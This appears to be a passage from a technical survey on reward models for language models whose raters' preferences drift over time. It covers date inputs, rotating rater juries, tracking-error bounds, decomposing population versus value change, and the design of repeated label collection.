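The date can be given to the model as text or as vectors. *Time-aware Prompting for Text Generation* (2022) compares a sentence such as "Today is 18 January 2015" with vectors computed from the year, month and day by a linear projection. The projection places dates on an axis, so the model doesn't have to learn their order from digits.

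In *AI-Augmented Surveys*, Kim and Lee (2023) train a model with a learned vector for each survey period, using answers to the General Social Survey, which has tracked American opinion since 1972. Their network resembles the one in jury learning and uses 50 numbers each to represent the question, the respondent and the period. A frozen 7-billion-parameter language model processes the question's text but not the period vector. The model predicted answers well for years in which the survey had not asked a given question, and its estimates agreed well with other organisations' polls from those years. Kim and Lee used it to trace support for same-sex marriage back through years when the survey hadn't covered it.

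So a date feature can capture real changes in opinion, even with a language model about as small as the one in the tDPO test. But five decades of survey data contain far more change than a few months of preference labels, and the surveys measured opinions on public issues, not preferences between chatbot answers. Nobody appears to have repeated the tDPO test on a reward model that uses a newer language model and real collection dates.

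### Which date to enter after training

Kim and Lee fill gaps in a record using data from before and after each gap. A deployed reward model has only earlier data, because it is used after its last labels were collected.

For dates after the last wave of labels, the model's behavior depends on the form of the date input. A model with a learned vector for each period has no vector for a new one. With kernel smoothing, the estimate stays close to the last wave because those labels are the nearest. A linear date input continues the trend. Suppose the rate for the cautious answer fell from 70% to 50% between two waves a year apart, so the reward difference went from 0.85 to 0. A straight line gives −0.85 after another year and −1.69 after two, which means rates of 30% and 16%. If the fall was a one-off reaction to a news story, the correct rate is still 50%, and two waves aren't enough to distinguish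 a one-off change from a trend.

*Flow-Corrected Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Contextual Bandits* (2026) deliberately extends trends, adjusting each old observation to the present by adding the estimated change per step multiplied by the number of steps since. But the method keeps re-estimating the trend from a rolling window of new feedback, so a wrong trend soon shows up in the data. A deployed reward model can't be corrected this way until the developer collects another wave of labels.

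Entering the last date with plenty of labels is the safer default. This treats preferences as unchanged since then, as a discounted model does, and any error grows until new labels arrive. If the date is left out, a model trained on dated prompts may behave unpredictably, and its underlying language model already has an implicit current year. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) inferred that year from the verb tenses that 13 models predicted for different years. On average, the inferred year fell within about ten months of the end of a model's training data, which may be far from the date of the preference labels.

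The developer should keep the chosen date fixed throughout a training run, because rewards learned from comparisons have no common zero across dates or across jurors. If the developer moved the date forward halfway through, the average reward could rise or fall even though the language model's answers had not changed.

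## Models in which both raters and dates vary

A date input shifts the reward for everyone at once, while a fixed rater vector stays the same however long ago the person labelled. A model can combine the two by giving each rater n a separate list of weights at each date t:

r_n,t(x, y) = w_n,t · V(x, y)

Here V is the set of shared reward functions from the low-rank models. Most raters label on only a few dates, so estimating all these weights requires a further assumption. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) makes the simplest one, which is that each user has a single session, keeps one fixed vector throughout it, and comes from a population that never changes.

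A developer can relax this assumption in two ways. One is to recruit new raters at every wave, keep each person's vector fixed and eventually retire the oldest raters. This requires a fresh, representative sample each time, but nobody has to come back. The other is to let each rater's vector change over time, which requires overlap raters (people who label in more than one wave) because a developer can't measure change from a single wave.

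### Renewing the raters

In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Rachel Freedman of the University of California, Berkeley, combines a low-rank reward model with a jury whose members change over time. The developer first learns V from a large set of comparisons and then freezes it. When enough time has passed for values to have shifted, the developer puts a small selection of the original questions to new people. Logistic regression with a penalty gives each newcomer's weights:

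ŵ = the w that minimises Σ −log σ(w · z) + λ‖w‖²

The sum runs over that person's comparisons, and z is V(x, chosen) − V(x, rejected). The penalty is necessary because some set of weights may fit all of a person's few choices perfectly, and without it the best fit would then be infinitely large weights. It pulls the weights towards zero rather than towards the average of earlier raters, because shrinking them towards that average would make newcomers look more like the people they replace and hide some of the change the developer wants to follow.

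The newcomers join a pool of potential jurors. To answer a question, the system has a language model write several candidate answers. Each juror's reward model ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Rankings avoid the problem that rewards have no common zero across jurors. They also depend only on the direction of a juror's weight vector, since doubling all the weights leaves the ranking unchanged. Freedman mainly uses instant-runoff voting because language models tend to write near-duplicate answers, and this rule prevents those answers from splitting the vote.

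The developer removes old jurors with a sliding window. Each time step adds N new jurors and drops anyone who joined ω or more steps ago. Unlike discounting old labels, this does not change V, so the first wave's comparisons still determine which reward functions are available.

### How far the jury can lag behind

Freedman derives an upper bound on the tracking error, which is the earth mover's distance between the jury's preferences and those of the current population. This distance is the smallest average shift in the jurors' directions that would make the jury match the population. It is 0 for a perfect match and 2 if every juror has one direction and everyone in the population has the opposite one.

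The proof goes from the jury to the population in three steps and adds up the distances:

tracking error ≤ estimation + sampling + staleness

Estimation error is the average gap between the jurors' fitted directions and their true ones. More comparisons per juror should reduce it, but more jurors don't. Sampling error comes from using a limited number of jurors to represent the populations they came from.

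Staleness arises because some jurors joined earlier. Suppose the population moves by at most δ per step. Jurors who joined j steps ago then come from a population at most jδ away from the current one. The window holds equal numbers who joined 0, 1, …, ω − 1 steps ago, so

staleness ≤ δ(0 + 1 + … + (ω − 1)) / ω = (ω − 1)δ / 2

A longer window provides more jurors, but on average they were recruited longer ago. For example, suppose a developer recruits 50 jurors per wave and the population moves by 0.02 per wave, a turn of about one degree. With six reward functions, sampling error is roughly proportional to one over the fifth root of the number of jurors. The theory doesn't give the constant of proportionality, so the table sets it to 1. The table leaves out estimation error, which doesn't vary systematically with the window's length.

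| Window | Jurors | Sampling | Staleness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 wave | 50 | 0.457 | 0 | 0.457 |
| 3 waves | 150 | 0.367 | 0.020 | 0.387 |
| 6 waves | 300 | 0.320 | 0.050 | 0.370 |
| 12 waves | 600 | 0.278 | 0.110 | 0.388 |
| 24 waves | 1,200 | 0.242 | 0.230 | 0.472 |

The best window here is six waves. It would be one wave if the population moved ten times as fast, and about 43 waves if it moved ten times as slowly.

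Because the sampling error shrinks with the fifth root of the number of jurors, halving it takes 32 times as many. This bound covers the whole distribution of preferences, and a single yes-or-no question can need far fewer jurors. With 300 random jurors, the share of votes on such a question has a standard error of at most 2.9 percentage points. The staleness term is also a worst case, since it assumes that the population keeps moving in one direction. If preferences swing back, older jurors may represent the current population quite well.

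A more serious problem is that the bound assumes each wave's recruits are drawn at random from the population. If the vendor starts hiring in a different region, the jury represents the vendor's pool rather than the deployment users.

The bound also doesn't show what caused a change that it tracks. Freedman calls the model of drift "intentionally agnostic" about whether people enter and leave the population or change their own values. As with pooled labels, these two kinds of change can look identical in the new jurors' vectors. The difference matters to a developer who is deciding whether the older jurors' vectors still describe those people, but not to one who only wants to match the current population.

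### Simulated jurors from three centuries

Nobody has preference data from the future, so Freedman tested the method on simulated people from the past. Each of the six reward functions scored answers on one concern from a psychological questionnaire about morality: care, equality, proportionality (reward according to merit), loyalty, authority or purity. Freedman chose by hand how much weight the simulated people gave each concern. Three-quarters of the 16th-century group were traditionalists with high weights on authority and purity, the 20th-century group was half traditionalist and half liberal, and 70% of the 21st-century group were progressives with negative weights on authority and purity. Claude Opus 5 wrote the answers, and separate instances of it rated how far each answer upheld or rejected each concern.

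Each simulated person made 20 comparisons, from which the method estimated six weights. Freedman checked how often the estimated and true weights gave the same ranking of two answers to a new question. This agreement was 0.91 for the 16th century, 0.86 for the 20th and 0.90 for the 21st. The test favored the method, because the simulated people followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly and the method already had the right six functions.

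Juries of 30 then voted on women's rights, marriage and the punishment of witchcraft. Freedman redrew each jury 200 times and recorded the most frequent winner under each of four voting rules. Juries from a single century chose the same winner under every rule in seven of nine cases, but a jury with ten members from each century did so on only one of the three questions. Under instant runoff and plurality (which counts only first choices), the mixed jury most often chose a 16th-century answer that denied women's rights. Under the other two rules, which use the full rankings, it more often chose an answer giving the vote to women who had worked in wartime factories and hospitals. When values change quickly, a long window could therefore make the outcome depend on the voting rule, an effect the bound doesn't include.

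The experiment shows that the parts of the method work together and that 20 comparisons can be enough under ideal conditions. It doesn't show how values really changed, since the winner for a uniform group "largely follows by construction", as Freedman acknowledges. The juries also came directly from each century, so the experiment didn't test the sliding window.

In one plainly unrealistic result, the 20th-century jury most often chose an answer saying that magistrates have a duty to punish witches. With the average weights for a 20th-century traditionalist, this answer scores 4.8, while an answer calling the alleged crimes imaginary scores −0.1. Few Western conservatives of the 20th century wanted witch trials, presumably because they didn't believe in witches, but none of the six functions represents a factual belief.

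### Values outside the frozen functions

Similarly, the bound doesn't cover any part of a juror's reward that the frozen functions can't express, because it defines the juror's true direction as the best approximation those functions allow. The tracking error can therefore be close to zero even when the jury is wrong about something that people have started to care about.

Recruiting new jurors doesn't solve this, just as collecting more comparisons didn't help with the rater who cared about humour. Reusing the original questions makes the gap harder to notice, because their answers may never differ in the way that now matters.

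A developer could include some new questions in each wave and hold back some of each newcomer's choices as a test. If the model predicts these choices less accurately than it predicted the first raters' choices from the same number of comparisons, V may be missing something. The developer would then have to relearn V and refit the earlier raters from their stored comparisons, which would undo much of the saving from freezing V.

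This limits how well the method can serve its purpose of preventing value lock-in, where a widely used AI system holds a society to the values of the time when developers trained it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled how norms evolve when people use AI frequently and found that lock-in is a prominent risk if alignment doesn't adapt. A jury with new members and frozen functions adapts, but only on the dimensions where the original raters disagreed.

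### Letting each rater's vector move

Recommendation systems had to deal with changing tastes long before language models did. Koren (2009), in *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, used more than 100 million dated film ratings from about half a million Netflix customers. Each film had a fixed vector, and each customer's vector changed over time. The k-th number in customer u's vector was

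p_uk(t) = p_uk + α_uk · dev_u(t) + p_uk,t

The first term is constant. In the second, dev_u(t) grows with the distance from the average date of the customer's ratings, so α_uk sets the strength of a gradual trend. The third applies to a single day and can account for a passing mood.

Koren's full model also let each film's popularity and each customer's generosity change over time. With vectors of ten numbers, its error was 0.8971 stars, slightly lower than the 0.9009 of a standard model with fixed vectors of 200 numbers. The changing vectors may account for only part of this improvement, because letting generosity change also reduced the error of a simpler model with no information about taste, from 0.9771 to 0.9605. A reward model would probably benefit less, since a rater's generosity affects the scores of both answers equally and cancels out when the rater compares them.

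Koren also tried discounting old ratings, but predictions were most accurate with no discount. This differs from NS-DPO's results on simulated drift, where old labels often contradicted new ones. Much of a Netflix customer's taste persisted, and even outdated ratings helped to show which films appeal to the same people. Koren also warns that members of a household may share an account, so that a change of viewer looks like a change of taste. The same problem would arise if several people used one crowd-work account.

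Sun, Varshney and Subbian (2011), in *Dynamic Matrix Factorization*, replaced Koren's trend with a general rule for how a vector moves from one step to the next. The simplest case is a random walk:

w_n,t = w_n,t−1 + a random step with variance q

A Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking moving objects, then updates the estimate as new data arrive. For a single weight, let P be the variance of the old estimate and R the variance of an estimate from the new wave alone. The update is

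new estimate = old estimate + G × (new wave's estimate − old estimate), where G = (P + q) / (P + q + R)

Suppose a rater's estimated weight on caution was 0.85 after the first wave, with variance P = 0.01, and the second wave alone suggests 0.45, with variance R = 0.04. Assuming that people never change means setting q to 0, which gives a G of 0.2 and a new estimate of 0.77. With q = 0.03, G is 0.5 and the new estimate is 0.65. Unlike in the variational models, the variance also grows by q for each wave that a rater misses, so estimates become less certain for people who haven't labelled recently.

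The difficulty is choosing q. Sun and colleagues estimate it from how users move between ratings given at different dates, which is impossible if nobody rates on more than one date. They tested the method only on artificial data, with 500 users who each supplied about 50 ratings over 20 steps. Tracking came close to the best possible accuracy, but the data followed the same rule of movement that the method assumes.

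Real preferences may not follow a random walk, which never settles. *PEARL* argues that people change quickly for a while and then stabilise. Its test of gradual change shifts the preferences of 75% of simulated users for three rounds, then holds them fixed. A filter with one constant q would tend to react too slowly during such a shift and too strongly to noise afterwards. Some delay is unavoidable, as *PREFER* found in its simulations, because a system can detect a change only from feedback that follows it.

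### Tracking a user through text

Most recent work on changing users concerns chatbots that adapt to one person's history, not reward models built from raters' labels. *HyperTrace* (2026) describes a user through several weighted hypotheses in ordinary language, such as that the user wants concise details or more cautious wording. After each choice the user makes, the system gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted it and adds new ones. Because a hypothesis can mention anything, the system isn't limited to a fixed set of reward functions.

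*LATTE* (2026) forecasts a user's next state from a sequence of earlier ones. It measures each state relative to other people's responses to the same items, which removes differences that come from the items. This could also hide a value change that everyone shares, because people's relative positions would stay the same.

*WASP* (Xie, Liao and colleagues, 2026) represents each user as a fixed-size set of vectors. When new text from the user arrives, a network uses it to update the vectors and produce a small set of extra weights for the language model. A learned gate controls how much of the old state carries over. The system generates personalised text, not a reward, but the researchers also measured how quickly a user's old text loses its value as evidence.

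An unpersonalised model was shown one block of earlier text and scored on how well it predicted what the user wrote later. The scores are cross-entropies, so lower is better.

| Text shown to the model | Product reviews | Paper abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Same user, most recent | 2.451 | 1.993 |
| Same user, random earlier | 2.474 | 2.041 |
| Same user, oldest | 2.497 | 2.054 |
| Another user | 2.539 | 2.058 |
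| None | 2.523 | 2.046 |

For reviews, using a user's most recent text instead of their oldest improved the score by 0.046, slightly more than the 0.042 gained by using the user's oldest text instead of another user's. For abstracts, using the author's oldest text was hardly better than using another author's and slightly worse than using no text. A fixed vector from old data could therefore lose much of its value even though it describes the right person. But people review different products and researchers take up new topics, so these figures reflect changes in subject as well as in taste.

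Xie and colleagues also ran a more controlled test with simulated users who liked or disliked four film genres. A second batch of ratings reversed some of these preferences, confirmed others and omitted the rest. The updated state gave the right answer for 100% of reversed preferences and 99.7% of omitted ones. A version without recurrent updates was right about only 1% of the reversed preferences. The task was easy in that the new ratings stated each reversal outright, and the network had trained on 96,000 similar examples. On real reviews, updating the state raised a measure of word overlap with the user's own text only from 0.329 to 0.336.

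People often don't announce that their preferences have changed. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can infer these changes from six months of generated conversation for each of 360 simulated users. In one example, a user who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and now prefers direct advice, but mentions only the new job. The model then chooses among five responses. When a preference has changed, one of the wrong responses usually fits the old preference. Li and colleagues treat the model as a reward model that has to infer the user's current state from the conversation history.

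The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly on 52.8% of the 4,245 questions. On average, 29.2% of a model's errors were the outdated response, and every model exceeded the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong responses. All 25 were also less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, by 2.7 percentage points on average. Both gaps are small, so outdated beliefs explain only a modest share of the errors. The questions were also hard for other reasons, including that Li and colleagues had kept only those that five models got wrong without the history.

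In a follow-up on 200 questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 28.5% and Gemini 4 Argon 63.5% with the full history, and neither did better when given only the relevant conversations. Adding a sentence to those conversations that stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points, respectively. The models could use a changed preference when it was stated, but often failed to infer it from the event. People usually could infer it. In a check of 60 questions, a majority of three human judges picked the intended new preference 87% of the time after reading the user's side of the conversation about the event.

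Searching the history for relevant passages lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences from 52.1% to between 40% and 43%, because a conversation about a new job seldom resembles a question about how to phrase advice. A random-walk rater vector changes only when the rater makes new comparisons, so it can't use such a conversation. A developer who learns that a rater has changed jobs would still have to ask them for new labels.

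## Which inputs can separate population change from value change

A reward model given only the collection date can't separate population change from value change, because its date term captures every difference between collection waves, including new instructions and prompts. The drift simulated in NS-DPO could represent either change.

A single new rater can distort a date term. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), three raters labelled the third round of texts. The two returning raters found stigma in 30.0% and 24.7% of the items, while the new rater found it in 66.7%, which raised the average from 27% to 40%. A model given only the date would learn 40% as the normal rate for that round.

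Leaving out the date causes the opposite error. A model that has only rater vectors can represent a difference between waves only as a difference between raters. If the raters are all new, their vectors account for the whole change.

### Splitting a change between group shares and group rates

A model given both the rater's group and the date can estimate each group's rate in each wave. Demographers have a standard way to turn such rates into an explanation. If group g supplies a share s_g of the labels and chooses the cautious answer at a rate m_g, the pooled rate is Σ s_g m_g. In 1955, Evelyn Kitagawa split the difference between two such averages into two parts:

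change in pooled rate = Σ_g Δs_g × (average m_g) + Σ_g (average s_g) × Δm_g

Here Δ is the second wave minus the first, and each average is over the two waves. The first sum is the composition effect and the second is the rate effect. The formula treats the two populations symmetrically, as *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (2015) notes, so neither wave is the baseline. Sociologists such as Glenn Firebaugh adapted the approach to public opinion.

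In a third version of the painkiller example, both kinds of change happen at once.

| | Group A's rate | Group B's rate | Share of labels | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave 1 | 80% | 40% | 75% A, 25% B | 70% |
| Wave 2, both changes | 70% | 30% | 50% A, 50% B | 50% |

The composition effect is −0.25 × 75 + 0.25 × 35 = −10 points. The rate effect is 0.625 × (−10) + 0.375 × (−10) = −10 points. Half of the fall therefore comes from the new mix of raters and half from lower rates within the groups. Restoring the original mix would raise the second wave's rate to 60%, still below the first wave's 70%.

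The split can depend on the formula. *Visualizing the Dynamics of Opinion Change* (Keskintürk, 2026) uses a version that takes the first wave as the baseline and adds a third term for the interaction between changing shares and changing rates. That term is zero in the example above because both groups' rates fell by the same amount. If group A's rate had fallen by 20 points and group B's had stayed at 40%, the pooled rate would still be 50%. Keskintürk's version would then give −10 points for composition, −15 for change within groups and +5 for the interaction, while Kitagawa's would give −7.5 for composition and −12.5 for change within groups. Both are correct, so a developer who reports such a split should specify the formula.

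Keskintürk applies the method to American support for laws against interracial marriage, with birth cohorts as the groups. Support fell from 32.2% in the late 1970s to 27.5% in the early 1980s. Cohort replacement accounted for nearly all of that decline (4.5 points), and change within cohorts accounted for 0.5 points. Support then fell from 23.3% in the late 1980s to 16.4% in the early 1990s, with change within cohorts contributing 4.3 points and replacement 2.5.

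These formulas apply to choice rates, not rewards. On the reward scale, group A's fall from 80% to 70% is a drop of 0.54, and group B's fall from 40% to 30% is a drop of 0.44. A model whose date term shifts every group's reward equally can't reproduce the example exactly, so the developer has to let the date affect each group differently.

### Turnover inside a group

The method assumes that, within each group, joining and leaving are unrelated to opinion. This is often reasonable for birth cohorts, because people can join one later only by moving into the country. The assumption is less safe for demographic groups of raters, since a vendor can replace everyone in a group at once.

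Suppose that 80% of the people in group A always choose the cautious answer and the rest never do. If the vendor draws 30 members at random for the first wave and a different 30 for the second, the group's rate will typically differ by about 10 points between the waves (one standard deviation). That difference is as large as group A's fall in the example, and the formula would count it as a change in the group's values although nobody changed. Collecting more labels from the same 60 people wouldn't reduce this chance variation. Recruiting more raters would, but it wouldn't correct a systematic difference, such as one caused by the vendor recruiting group A from another website in the second wave.

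### Why rater and date need overlap raters

Identifying each rater solves the problem of turnover inside groups, but only if some people label in both waves. Take the low-rank model with a fixed vector w_n for each rater and a date term b_t that everyone shares:

r_n,t(x, y) = (w_n + b_t) · V(x, y)

In this model, a population change means that the second wave's raters have different vectors, and a value change means that b₂ differs from b₁.

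Suppose that no rater appears in both waves. Choose any list c of K numbers, and define a second set of parameters:

- for first-wave raters, w′_n = w_n, and b′₁ = b₁
- for second-wave raters, w′_n = w_n + c, and b′₂ = b₂ − c

The first wave's rewards are unchanged because none of their parameters changed. In the second wave,

w′_n + b′₂ = (w_n + c) + (b₂ − c) = w_n + b₂

so those rewards are unchanged too. Both sets of parameters give every observed choice the same probability, and this holds for every c and any number of labels. The data therefore can't favour one set over the other.

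In the painkiller example, the average reward difference between the cautious and blunt answers fell from 0.85 to 0. Two sets of parameters can explain this drop. In the first, the date term lowers everyone's difference by 0.85, and the new raters resemble the original ones. In the second, the date has no effect, and the new raters care less about caution. The two sets differ only in what they predict the first wave's raters would choose today, and nobody has asked those raters again.

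A single overlap rater m is enough to separate population change from value change in this model. Rater m's first-wave comparisons determine w_m + b₁ and the second-wave comparisons determine w_m + b₂, provided that each set is large and varied enough to estimate all K numbers. Subtracting the first from the second gives b₂ − b₁. The earlier trick fails because adding c to w_m would change rater m's predicted choices in the first wave. Overlap can also form a chain, with one rater linking the first and second waves and another linking the second and third.

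Economists face the same problem when they separate a worker's contribution to wages from the employer's. *Complementarities in Sparse Two-Sided Interaction Models* (2025) gives the same proof for workers and firms. If no worker moves between two sets of firms, subtracting a constant from the contribution of every worker in one set and adding it to the contribution of every firm in that set leaves all wages unchanged.

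The shared date term assumes that all raters change in the same way. If they don't, the overlap raters' labels show only how those raters changed, and the developer has to assume that everyone else changed similarly.

### Different scales in different waves

Having some of the same raters in both periods is not enough if the model's scale also changes. During the 107th US Senate (2001–2002), one senator left the Republican party and control passed to the Democrats. *Assessing differences in legislators' revealed preferences* (Lofland, Rodríguez and Moser, 2016) tests whether this changed how senators voted. Mostly the same people voted before and after, but on different motions, so models fitted separately to the two periods had no common scale. With K dimensions, at least K + 1 senators must keep the same positions to link the periods. The paper's model estimates which senators these are,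 but it has to assume that they exist. The paper reports evidence that switching parties might affect voting, but none that losing or gaining the majority did.

A developer who relearns V in each wave, instead of freezing it, has the same difficulty. Repeating some comparisons across waves helps, because the developer can then align the two versions of V on the same responses.

Psychologists use repeated items in a similar way. When two groups answer a test differently, the groups may differ in the trait the test measures, or some questions may work differently for them. Researchers usually separate these two explanations with an anchor, a question they assume works the same for both groups. *Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) shows how a bad anchor distorts the results. In its example, three of five questions work the same for both groups, and the other two raise the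 second group's log-odds of a positive answer by 0.6 and 0.8. If the researcher uses the last question as the anchor, the three sound questions appear biased against the second group by 0.8, and that group's average trait level appears 0.8 too high. The predicted answers are the same as with a sound anchor.

For a reward model, an anchor would be a comparison on which the developer assumes that values haven't changed, such as one between a correct sum and a wrong one. An anchor can't replace overlap raters, because it fixes the date term in only one direction. In a model with functions for caution and directness, an anchor for directness leaves the change in caution undetermined, and anchoring both would mean assuming that no values had changed.

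### Shrinkage gives an answer without evidence

Training software may give no warning that the waves are unconnected. Ordinary least squares has no unique solution in that case, but *Ridge Estimation of High Dimensional Two-Way Fixed Effect Regression* (He and Robin, 2026) proves that ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, always has one. *Mixed-Effects Methods for Search and Matching Research* (2023) makes a similar point about models that treat people and firms as random draws from a distribution. Reward models with shrinkage work the same way, so they produce an estimate of value change even with no overlap raters.

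That estimate depends on the prior, meaning the assumptions built into the model before it sees any data. Suppose the prior says that raters' leanings towards caution vary around a common average with a standard deviation of 1, and that date effects have a standard deviation of s. With N raters in each wave and plenty of labels from each, the model attributes this fraction of the difference between the waves to the date:

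s² / (s² + 2/N)

| Assumed size of date effects, s | 30 raters per wave | 300 raters per wave |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13% | 60% |
| 1 | 94% | 99% |

The model can attribute the same fall in the rate for the cautious answer almost entirely to population change or to value change, depending on a setting that the developer may have chosen for other reasons. The estimate of value change grows with the number of raters because the model treats both pools as random samples of one population, and two large random samples should have similar averages. If the vendor has started hiring in another country, that assumption is false, and a larger pool gives more weight to the wrong explanation.

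Wallin and Huang also describe choosing the version with the smallest sum of absolute item differences. This sets the median difference to zero and gives the right answer in their example, where three of the five questions work the same for both groups. For a reward model, the equivalent would be to assume that most preferences haven't changed.

With only a few overlap raters, the estimate is possible but fragile. He and Robin found that, in French wage data, least squares gave a negative covariance between worker and firm effects while ridge regression gave a positive one, even within the largest connected part of the network. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* takes no position on what causes drift.

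### Age, birth year and date

Adding raters' ages and birth years might seem to help, because people may change as they grow older, because times change, or because each generation is different. But date = birth year + age, so a model can't estimate a separate linear effect for each. Write the rate for the cautious answer as

rate = μ + α × age + π × date + γ × birth year

Adding any number s to α and γ and subtracting it from π changes the rate by s × (age + birth year − date), which is always zero. The rows of this table therefore all predict the same rate for any given real person on any given date.

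| Points per year of | Age | Date | Birth year |
|---|---|---|---|
| People grow more cautious with age | +1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Everyone grows more cautious over time | 0 | +1 | −1.5 |
| Ageing outweighs a trend away from caution | +1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

Overlap raters don't help separate the effects of age, collection date and birth year, since someone who returns a year later is also a year older. Random effects and age bands of unequal width don't help either, according to *The Age-Period-Cohort-Interaction Model for Describing and Investigating Inter-Cohort Deviations* (2019). The problem affects only straight-line trends, and the data do determine curves and other departures from a straight line, according to *Systematic simulation of age-period-cohort analysis* (2023).

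A reward model can still go wrong if the developer holds the date fixed after the last wave but keeps entering users' true ages and birth years, because age and birth year then no longer sum to the date. For the same person four years later, the first row predicts a rise of 4 points, the second no change and the third a rise of 6 points. The developer can avoid this by omitting one of the three inputs.

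Fosse and Winship (2023), in *The Anatomy of Cohort Analysis*, propose replacing the three undetermined effects with two trends that the data determine. The first is how a cohort changes over time, with a slope of α + π, or +1 point a year in all three rows. The second is how successive cohorts differ at the same age, with a slope of π + γ, or −0.5. Fosse and Winship take the idea from the demographer Norman Ryder, who called the separate contributions of age, date and cohort "a question without an answer". Their full model replaces the slopes with curves and adds fluctuations common to all cohorts, plus terms for particular combinations of age and date. The model shows that the strength of Americans' identification with a political party declines steeply from one cohort to the next and rises strongly within cohorts, trends that are hard to see in a plain graph.

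The trend within cohorts is more useful here, because a lasting change in someone's preferences is a value change whether it comes from ageing or from wider social change. But the trend tracks a cohort rather than the same individuals, so changes in which raters make up the cohort can still distort it.

Researchers who need the separate effects can add assumptions and report a range for each. *Digital exclusion among middle-aged and older adults in China* (2026) does this with Fosse and Winship's bounding method. In the table above, if the date effect is assumed to be between 0 and +1, the age effect is between 0 and +1 and the birth-year effect is between −1.5 and −0.5.

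### How overlap raters can mislead

People who return for a second survey may differ from those who don't. Two years after its 2006 interviews, the General Social Survey reinterviewed 1,536 of 2,000 people, a weighted response rate of 79.7% among those still eligible. *An Analysis of Panel Attrition and Panel Change* (Smith and Son, 2010) found a statistically significant bias on 28 of 132 variables, averaging only 1.6 percentage points. Crowd workers may be less predictable. In *Dropout in a Longitudinal Survey of Amazon Mechanical Turk Workers*, the odds of answering the second survey were 2.6 to 3.8 times as high for workers over 45 as for those aged 18 to 24.

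Losing one kind of rater doesn't necessarily bias the measured change, because the developer compares each remaining rater's new labels with their earlier ones. Dropout does bias it when raters whose preferences change are more or less likely to quit than the others. Suppose 20 of 100 raters turn against cautious answers and half of those 20 quit, while everyone else stays. Only 10 of the remaining 90 have changed, so the developer finds that 11% of raters changed instead of 20%.

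Labelling can also change how people label. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) asked 25 raters to identify persuasion techniques in dialogues. Over four weeks, each rater labelled the same 30 texts before and after labelling about 175 others. The average time per text fell from 6.6 to 5.9 minutes. Experts marked 2.29 techniques per text, up from 2.06, while non-experts marked 2.51, down from 2.68, so the overall average barely changed. Practice may not have caused these changes, because the raters also attended a session after the first round that clarified the task.

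Evidence from opinion surveys is mixed on whether taking part changes people's later answers. *Panel Conditioning in the General Social Survey* (Halpern-Manners, Warren and Torche, 2017) found convincing evidence that it did for at least some questions. Pew Research Center's *Measuring the Risks of Panel Conditioning in Survey Research* found little sign of this in its own panel. Preference labelling is more repetitive than either survey, so a developer shouldn't assume that the effect is small.

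The standard remedy for dropout is a refreshment sample, a new random sample drawn in a later wave. Okubo (2026), in *Identifying Panel Conditioning with Refreshment Samples*, shows that this sample can't fully separate dropout from practice effects without further assumptions. For a yes-or-no question, Okubo cites earlier worst-case bounds on the practice effect that are as wide as the dropout rate, so if 20% of raters leave, the effect could lie anywhere in a 20-percentage-point range.

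New instructions are a problem even when the same raters return, because they can change everyone's labels at once. The examples in the instructions may matter as much as the rules. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) studied the instructions for 14 crowd-written language datasets and found that, on average, 72.7% of a dataset's instruction examples shared one dominant word pattern, which workers could easily copy.

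Finally, returning raters can contradict their earlier judgments without having changed their values. Ten people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) judged the same pairs of responses again after three days. They preferred the same response 73.9% of the time if they had first called it much better, and 58.6% if they had called it slightly better. Random reversals largely cancel out, so the developer should check whether more reversals go one way than the other. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) included such a test, with 80 hidden repeats for each of two raters, who marked sentences as annoying or not. The share of sentences one rater marked annoying rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between batches. But on the repeats, that rater switched to "annoying" only twice and never away from it, too few changes to tell drift from chance.

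### A design for collecting the labels

A developer can keep a fixed set of comparisons, with the responses stored word for word, and mix them unmarked into the raters' ordinary work. In each wave of collection, some raters return and others join through the same recruitment process as before. Everyone judges the fixed set under the original instructions.

Returning raters and newcomers alone still can't separate value change, population change and the effect of practice, because they provide only two measurements for three unknowns. The change among returning raters combines value change with practice, and the difference between the first labels of the old and new pools combines value change with population change. Asking the first wave's raters to repeat the fixed set after a few weeks of labelling provides a third measurement, which mostly reflects practice because their values have had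 little time to change.

Applied to the third version of the painkiller example, with a practice effect of −2 points, the design would produce these rates for the cautious answer:

| Raters | When they judge the fixed set | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| First-wave raters | Start of wave 1 | 70% |
| First-wave raters | After a few weeks of labelling | 68% |
| First-wave raters | Wave 2 | 58% |
| New raters | Start of wave 2 | 50% |

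The practice effect is the difference between the first two rows. The fall from 68% to 58% is value change, because the raters were already practised at both points. Without practice, the first-wave raters would now be at 60%, so the remaining 10-point gap between them and the newcomers is population change. The design gives the same split as Kitagawa's formula without using the raters' groups, and turnover within a group no longer counts as value change.

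This calculation assumes that practice has the same effect after a year as after a few weeks. To check that, the developer needs raters with different amounts of experience in the same wave. Okubo shows that the recruitment schedule matters. If new raters join only every second wave, the developer can't tell whether the practice effect grows steadily or levels off. Recruiting in waves 1, 3 and 6 makes it possible to distinguish the two, if the developer follows the raters for long enough.

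When the instructions have to change, a random half of the returning raters can judge part of the fixed set under the new version while the other half judges the same part under the old one. The difference between their judgements measures the effect of the instructions. *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis* (2022) similarly compared three versions on the same images, using different people for each so that nobody carried over what they had learned. Pay and session length should also stay the same, because Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that working conditions can shift a rater's judgements.

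The number of returning raters limits precision more than the number of comparisons does. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average change among 100 returning raters has a standard error of at least 2 points, however many comparisons each person makes. A third wave helps distinguish lasting changes from temporary ones, a distinction that *Measuring change and stability in personal culture using panel data* draws for 183 survey items.

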